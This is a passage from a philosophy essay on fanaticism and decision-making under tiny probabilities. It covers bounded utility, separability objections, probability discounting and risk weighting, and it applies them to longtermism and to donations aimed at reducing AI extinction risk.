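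- Perhaps an ε chance is never better than any sure good, however small. Then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even the faintest benefit at the higher one.

An agent with a bounded utility function violates Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying the value of every outcome by the same positive number shouldn't change her preferences. If her utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000), she prefers a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one person for sure. Yet she prefers saving 1,000 people for sure to a 1 per cent chance of saving a million. Wilkinson finds this absurd, because each life is worth the same and the second choice only multiplies the numbers of lives in the first by 1,000.

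Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson reply in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2025) that an agent's attitude to risk may reasonably depend on the stakes. This seems right. Someone who would gamble with one life but not with a thousand may just be more careful when more people could die, and needn't think that the thousandth life matters less. Scale Independence allows some caution, since an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved satisfies it. But it forbids caution that grows with the stakes, which a defender of a bound already thinks is reasonable.

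### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

A more troubling objection comes from population ethics. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit pointed out that if the value of a world is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, then whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson extends this objection to choices under risk with his principle of **Background Independence**, which requires that adding the same known, unaffected value to every outcome never changes the ranking of two prospects.

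Most bounded utility functions fail because they can make the better option depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Suppose again that utility is n/(n + 1,000), where n is now the total number of people who live anywhere. An agent can save 1,000 people for sure or take a half chance of saving 2,400. Which option has the higher expected utility depends on how many other people there are.

| People living elsewhere | Save 1,000 for sure | Half chance of saving 2,400 |
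|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50000 | 0.35294 |
| 5,000 | 0.85714 | 0.85714 |
| 100,000 | 0.99020 | 0.99021 |

She saves the 1,000 if nobody lives elsewhere, but gambles if 100,000 people live in a galaxy she can never reach. Her choice switches when the population elsewhere is 5,000, so she might need to find out how many people live in other galaxies or lived in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to rescue. With a large background population, her utility function is nearly linear over the range her choice affects, and she behaves much like someone who maximises the expected number of lives.

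If an agent's utility function is bounded, the lives of distant people can also make whatever she does here seem trivial. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, it isn't plausible that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty has only trivial value because many wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

One kind of bounded function, 1 − e^(−n/K), passes Wilkinson's test. Adding b distant people multiplies the gap between each outcome's utility and the upper limit by the same number, e^(−b/K), so the ranking of prospects stays the same. Thornley and MacAskill chose this shape for their risk-averse AI, but it again has no lower limit if lives of suffering count as negative numbers. The agent will then accept any fixed loss to avoid a minute chance of enough suffering. Russell (2021) proves more generally, in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, that given the finite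 Sure Thing Principle and a few other assumptions, anyone who satisfies Background Independence must be a fanatic about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both.

The exponential function also fails a version of the test by Beckstead and Thomas, in which the distant population is uncertain and correlated with luck nearby. Let K be 1,000, and suppose that 28,000 people live in a distant galaxy if a coin lands heads and nobody does if it lands tails. The agent has two options:

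- She can create 28 quadrillion good lives here if the coin lands heads.
- She can create 28,000 good lives here if a certain event happens, which has a probability of one in two trillion and can happen only if the coin lands tails.

The first option offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but she chooses the second. On heads, the 28,000 distant people already bring her utility so close to its limit that 28 quadrillion more add less than a trillionth to it. She therefore cares more about a tiny chance of having some people on tails. If the distant galaxy were empty however the coin landed, she would choose the first option.

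### Worse for everyone

A bound can also lead an agent to act against the interests of the people she is trying to help. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) considers agents who think the value of a world is the total well-being in it, but who maximise the expectation of a bounded function of that total. Kosonen shows that these agents sometimes choose prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

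The numbers from the Egyptian example illustrate the problem. An agent can give 1,000 people one extra good year each, or toss a coin and give each person 2.4 extra years on heads and nothing on tails. If a prospect is better for a person when it gives her more expected good years, the coin toss is better for all 1,000 people, since it gives each an expected 1.2 years. But an agent whose utility for a total of n extra years is n/(n + 1,000) chooses the guaranteed year, because its expected utility is 0.5 and that of the coin toss is about 0.353.

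Kosonen finds violations even when people are themselves averse to risk over years of life, in which case the sure year may really be better for them. An agent could avoid these violations by adding up everyone's utilities, but if there can always be more people, that sum is unbounded even when each person's utility is bounded.

This cost doesn't favour every rival to a bound. Kosonen also argues that ignoring very small probabilities leads to violations of the same principle.

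### Russell's three lotteries

The objections about Egypt and distant galaxies rely on **separability**, the general idea that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on parts of the world that neither affects. Russell's most important result is that fanatics can't fully accept separability either.

He starts with a St Petersburg lottery over lives and adds one flip of a separate "bonus" coin. If the first heads in the St Petersburg game comes on flip n, the three lotteries create the following numbers of happy lives:

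- W creates 2^n lives, whatever the bonus coin does.
- X creates one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and 2 × 2^n − 1 lives if it lands tails.
- Y is the same as X with the bonus coin's heads and tails swapped.

| | Bonus heads, n = 1 | Bonus heads, n = 2 | Bonus heads, n = 3 | Bonus tails, n = 1 | Bonus tails, n = 2 | Bonus tails, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
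| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W twice | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of creating 3, a 1/8 chance of creating 7, and so on. W has the same chances of creating 2, 4, 8 lives, and so on. W therefore beats X by stochastic dominance, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given number of lives and more likely to reach some. W beats Y for the same reason.

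Now suppose one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, replacing X with W here is an improvement whatever happens there, and so is replacing Y with W there. Two copies of W must therefore be better than X and Y together. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so if only the number of happy lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other.

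Russell keeps stochastic dominance, as almost everyone in this debate does, so what is best here sometimes depends on what is happening far away. This should lower our confidence in the intuition behind the Egyptology objection. Beckstead and Thomas had already written that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, and that they objected to the dramatic ones that timidity requires. A bounded agent's preference for 28,000 improbable lives over 28 quadrillion probable ones is a dramatic violation.

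An agent with bounded utility can even keep full separability. Russell describes an agent who applies one bounded function to the number of people nearby, applies another to the number far away, and adds the results. For this agent, it matters where people live. Suppose both functions are n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of people, and 100,000 people live in one galaxy and none in the other. Moving 1,000 of them to the empty galaxy raises total utility from 0.99 to 1.49 without making anyone's life better. And no number of new people in a crowded galaxy can make up for losing most of the population of another. These are strange views about the value of lives, but a fanatic cannot combine full separability with stochastic dominance.

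### A weaker separability principle

One could try to rescue the argument for fanaticism by limiting separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell shows that this version is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism, but he doubts there is any reason to accept it that isn't also a reason to accept the full principle. Wilkinson agrees in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The limited principle would still let our choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game.

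Wilkinson proposes instead that we ignore the background whenever it is statistically independent of our options. It isn't independent in Russell's proof, because the same coins determine what happens here and in the distant galaxy. It isn't independent in Beckstead and Thomas's correlated case either, so Wilkinson has to rely on a different argument, based on uncertainty about the background.

Wilkinson's main reason for accepting the weaker principle but not the full one is a restricted version of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose that, whatever we learned about ancient Egypt, we would face the same two options, except that every payoff would be raised or lowered by the same amount. If one option would be better whatever we learned, it is better now. This rule doesn't cover Lin's tickets, because each result of one coin leaves her comparing an unplayed ticket with a different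 sum of money. A fanatic can therefore accept the rule without contradiction.

However, Wilkinson acknowledges that the weaker principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost all of expected value theory. They rule out both a bound and much milder caution, such as preferring to save 1,000 people for sure over a 50% chance of saving 2,001. Anyone who thinks this preference is reasonable has a reason to doubt the weaker principle.

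His argument also works only if the background might be enormously bad as well as enormously good. If all that matters is the number of good lives, n, which can't fall below zero, then an agent with utility 1 − e^(−n/K) satisfies both the weaker principle and stochastic dominance without being a fanatic.

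## Curbing tiny probabilities without a bound, and the case for longtermism

A bounded agent refuses the devil's later tickets because better prizes eventually stop raising her utility by much. Someone who thinks every life saved matters as much as the one before might prefer to leave utility unbounded and change how much tiny probabilities count.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen traces the attempts to say how small. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference in daily risk of death between men of 47 and 37. More recently, Bradley Monton treats fifty tails in a row as if it won't happen, which puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though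 he lets other people set their own within reason. Nicholas Smith holds only that a rational agent may ignore small probabilities, not that she must.

The rule fails if it applies to single outcomes. Suppose a patient ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 10,000, and a drug has a 50 per cent chance of giving her ten more years. Those years could go in a million slightly different ways. If she lists these separately, each one falls below her threshold and the drug looks worthless. The rule doesn't specify how finely she should divide the possibilities.

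Beckstead and Thomas repair this with what they call **tail discounting**. The agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the worst and best ends of the range, each with a small probability ε, and averages the rest. It uses the ends only to break ties. Dividing an outcome more finely no longer matters, because the pieces stay in the same part of the order.

But the repaired rule treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. If the chance of creating 10^80 good lives is just below ε, the whole prize lies in the part she sets aside. If the chance of creating one life is just above ε, a small part of that prize still counts. She therefore prefers the chance of one life, however close the two probabilities are. An agent with bounded utility would never do this, because she takes the better prize when the probabilities are nearly equal. The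 repaired rule also permits some long shots. If ε is 0.00001, an agent who follows the rule still prefers a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff to any sure good.

Discounting also makes an agent disagree with her later self. Suppose her threshold is 1 per cent, and she must choose between saving 5 people for sure and a 2 per cent chance of saving 1,000. She ignores 1 percentage point of that 2 per cent, but the gamble is still worth about 10 lives, so she takes it. Now suppose she will get this choice only if a machine works, which has a probability of 40 per cent. Before she knows whether it works, the gamble has a 0.8 per cent chance of saving anyone, which is below her threshold. She therefore ignores it and prefers to commit herself to saving the 5, although she knows that she will want to gamble if the machine works. She would pay a little to take the choice away from her later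 self. Kosonen examines several ways to stop others from exploiting such reversals, including sticking to a plan made in advance, and finds serious problems with all of them.

### Weighting probabilities by risk

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets a cautious agent give small probabilities less weight without ignoring any of them. The agent has a utility function u and a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. A gamble that yields y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p)u(y) to the agent. If r(p) = p², a one-in-two chance gets a weight of one in four, and a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion.

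When a prospect has several outcomes, she starts with the utility of the worst and adds each further improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. If her utility equals dollars and r(p) = p², the St Petersburg gamble is worth

2 + ¼ × 2 + 1/16 × 4 + 1/64 × 8 + … = 2 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 3,

which seems a sensible price. But if the prizes are 4^n instead of 2^n, every term after the first is 3 and the sum is infinite again. Menger's reply to Daniel Bernoulli works here too.

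The agent is also still a fanatic if u is unbounded, because a large enough prize makes up for any r(p) above zero. To avoid this, she needs either a bounded u or an r that is zero for small probabilities. Buchak's formal theory excludes such an r, since r must rise whenever p does. Beckstead and Thomas point out that making r infinitely small below the threshold gives us tail discounting, which brings back the cliff. The theory already uses r to represent caution, so a bounded u would more naturally mean that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, which is hard to believe about saving lives.

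### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney has proposed a much weaker rule, under which an agent may choose any option unless another stochastically dominates it. Suppose she can save 10 people for sure or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 10 million. She may choose either, because the first option is more likely to save at least one person and the second is more likely to save at least 11, so neither dominates.

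She loses much of this freedom if she cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure how much value there is apart from her choice. Suppose this background value, B, is independent of her choice and of whether a gamble pays off. The sure option adds v to the total, and the long shot adds V with probability ε. Let u be any level of total value.

1. If she does nothing, the total reaches u only if B does.
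2. The sure good also gets it there when B falls short of u by no more than v.
3. The long shot gets it there when B falls short by no more than V and she wins. The probability of this is ε times the probability of such a shortfall.

The long shot therefore dominates if, at every level u, ε times the chance that B falls short of u by no more than V is greater than the chance that B falls short of u by no more than v. This can happen if B is so spread out that it rarely lands within v of any particular level, and if its tails thin out slowly. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than the normal distribution, has both properties. Half of its probability lies within one "scale" of the middle, and Wilkinson notes that a scale of at least v/ε is enough if V is large.

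In the example, v/ε is 10/0.001 = 10,000 lives. With a Cauchy distribution of that scale, the two options raise the chance of reaching various levels as follows.

| Level of total value, in lives above or below the middle of B | Added chance from saving 10 for sure, per million | Added chance from the long shot, per million |
|---|---|---|
| −100,000 | 3 | 31 |
| −10,000 | 159 | 250 |
| 0 | 318 | 500 |
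| 10,000 | 159 | 750 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 968 |

The long shot is also ahead at every other level, so she has to take it. If the scale were only 100, saving the 10 people would add about 31,700 per million at the middle level, while the long shot would add 500, and she could again choose either.

This result doesn't depend on expected value, which is undefined for a Cauchy distribution. It applies to any agent whose utility always rises with total value, even if that utility is bounded. A bound therefore doesn't protect her from a long shot once her uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide enough.

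Tarsney thinks we are very uncertain about the value of the universe, since we don't know how many beings live on other planets or whether the lives of animals on Earth have been good or bad on balance. He suggests that the middle half of our probability distribution for that value should span at least the value of a billion lives. As a rule of thumb, a long shot can dominate a sure good only if its probability is above the value of the sure good divided by that span. If the sure good is 10 lives, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million. Below it, the agent may refuse the long shot, however large its payoff.

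Unlike Monton's threshold, this one follows from the agent's own beliefs and what she would give up, but it falls as her uncertainty grows. If the span were a trillion lives, a Pascal who cared equally about everyone's happy days would have to give Bostrom's mugger his wallet.

Wilkinson uses the same fact to argue against people who reject fanaticism. Such a person ranks some long shot no higher than a sure good when nothing else is uncertain. But if she is unsure enough about how well life went in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the long shot. If she also accepts Background Independence, she already knows that she would lose this preference if she spent years on archaeology and learned the truth, whatever it turned out to be. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection, and finds it deeply irrational to keep a preference that one is certain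 to drop on learning more.

An agent who maximises a bounded utility function can answer that she rejects Background Independence, so some discoveries would leave her preferring the long shot. Her choices then depend on ancient history, but that was already a drawback of her view. Fanatics can't easily raise the objection either, since Lin, with her St Petersburg tickets, also has preferences she is sure to drop whatever she learns.

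### Does longtermism need fanaticism?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future often determine what is best to do now. Many of its defenders want to reduce existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Some of their best-known arguments rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom starts with an Earth that supports a billion people for another billion years. If each person lives a century, that makes 10^16 lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10^8 lives. If civilisation spreads through space and runs minds on computers, his estimate rises to 10^52 lives. Giving this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, he concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage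 point is worth 10^20 lives. His figures imply far more, 10^30 lives, because 1 per cent of 10^52 is 10^50, and a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^−20.

An argument that relies on a probability of 10^−20 will not persuade anyone who rejects fanaticism. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), regard this as one of the more plausible ways their view could fail. They answer that the probabilities aren't so small for society as a whole. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, and nobody thinks it fanatical to take precautions against a one-in-a-million chance of dying. They concede that the answer is less clear for a single donor.

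In Kosonen's calculation, a donor who gives $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about 2.5 lives. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1 per cent, and that spending $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Giving the $10,000 to this work instead would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 billion. To match 2.5 lives in expectation, the donation would have to protect 25 billion future people. With a population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, it would take 182 years for that many people to live. If humanity lasts 87,000 years, an estimate based on natural risks alone, 12 trillion people will live, and the donation is worth 1,200 lives in expectation.

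The donor can therefore ignore space settlement and digital minds. She can also use tail discounting without ignoring extinction. Much worse and much better futures both have a substantial probability, so extinction lies in the middle of the range, where the rule doesn't discount it. But the result depends on which cause she funds. Astronomers have already found nearly all of the largest asteroids, so looking for the rest would have to protect 83,000 trillion people to match the malaria charity.

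A bound limits how much a vast future can count. Suppose utility is n/(n + K), where n is the number of people who ever live, and b people have lived so far. If the world would otherwise end soon, even an endless future is worth at most b + K times as much as one extra life today. About 100 billion people have been born. If K is also 100 billion, the limit is 200 billion lives, and Bostrom's reduction of 10^−20 is worth two billionths of a life. The donor's 1-in-10-billion chance, however, is still worth almost 20 lives. If humanity will probably survive anyway, a bounded agent favours the future even more, because saving one more child adds almost nothing to a world whose utility is already near the bound.

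All of these figures rest on guesses, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011) that an uncertain estimate should be shrunk towards what we would have expected without it. Suppose that the values of projects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an estimate of x has a normally distributed error with standard deviation x. The corrected estimate is then x/(1 + x²). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 shrinks further, to about 0.01. This is good advice about rough calculations, but it relies on extremely good projects being very rare. It also changes only what an agent believes, so an agent with unbounded utility will still take a long shot if it has the higher expected value after the correction.

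In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one, to be repeated double or nothing. Following expected value, Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any are left is 1 in 840. An agent can refuse the bet without having a bounded utility function. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of Earths would turn down the first round. Longtermism doesn't require accepting the bet either, and someone who wants humanity to have a long future has an obvious reason to refuse it.

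### Is concern about AI extinction a Pascal's mugging?

Critics who compare worry about extinction from AI to Pascal's mugging tend to conflate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe with the probability that a particular person's money or work prevents it.

Pascal thought the mugger's story almost certainly false, but some people who work on AI put the risk of catastrophe far higher than Kosonen's 0.1 per cent. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Principles about tiny probabilities don't apply to an estimate that large, so anyone who thinks it much too high has to dispute it with evidence about AI.

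The second probability really is tiny. If the risk is 10 per cent and Kosonen's other assumptions hold, a $10,000 donation has a 1-in-100-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. If 10,000 researchers together lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 9, each would account for one in a million on average. By Buffon's threshold both should be ignored, and by Monton's neither should. The payoff, on the other hand, no longer needs to be vast. With 8 billion people alive today, the donation is worth about 80 present lives, against 2.5 from the malaria charity, before we count anyone in the future. (At a risk of 0.1 per cent it would be worth only 0.8, and the case would need future people after all.)

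Applying a threshold to each person's own chance of making a difference has bad results. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Suppose 10 million people can each launch an interceptor at a small cost, and each interceptor has an independent one-in-a-million chance of working. If everyone launches, the chance of success is about 99.995 per cent, but nobody launches if everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100,000. By the same reasoning, most people would have no reason to vote for the sake of affecting the result.

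The rule can also favour a plan that is plainly worse. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is just over 2 per cent, humanity has a billion years left, and two space programmes could extend that. The first gives a 3 per cent chance of two billion years and a 2 per cent chance of five billion. The second gives the same results except in one case, with a probability of 1 per cent, where it gives two billion years instead of five. When comparing each programme with doing nothing, the agent ignores the chance of five billion years because it falls below the threshold. The remaining prospects are worth 1.03 billion years for the first programme and 1.04 billion for the second, so the agent picks the second, even though its result is worse in that one case and the same in all others.

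Kosonen suggests that people who discount tiny probabilities should instead ask whether everyone facing the same choice would together have a real chance of making a difference. This test distinguishes AI risk from the mugging. Many donors and researchers together may well change the probability of a catastrophe, but even if a googolplex of people paid the mugger, he would be no more likely to have magic powers.

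A reader of a summary of Kosonen's paper objected that a consequentialist has no reason to care about this collective probability, since she controls only her own choice. This is fair, but only an agent who ignores probabilities below a threshold needs the collective probability, to avoid letting the asteroid hit. An agent who maximises expected value can multiply her own small chance by what is at stake. If the agent with a threshold refuses to use the collective probability, she can call a small donation to AI safety a mugging, but she has to call launching an interceptor one too.

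Governments and AI companies are in a different position from the donor. A regulation that cut a 10 per cent risk by a tenth would have a 1-in-100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is a hundred times Buffon's threshold.
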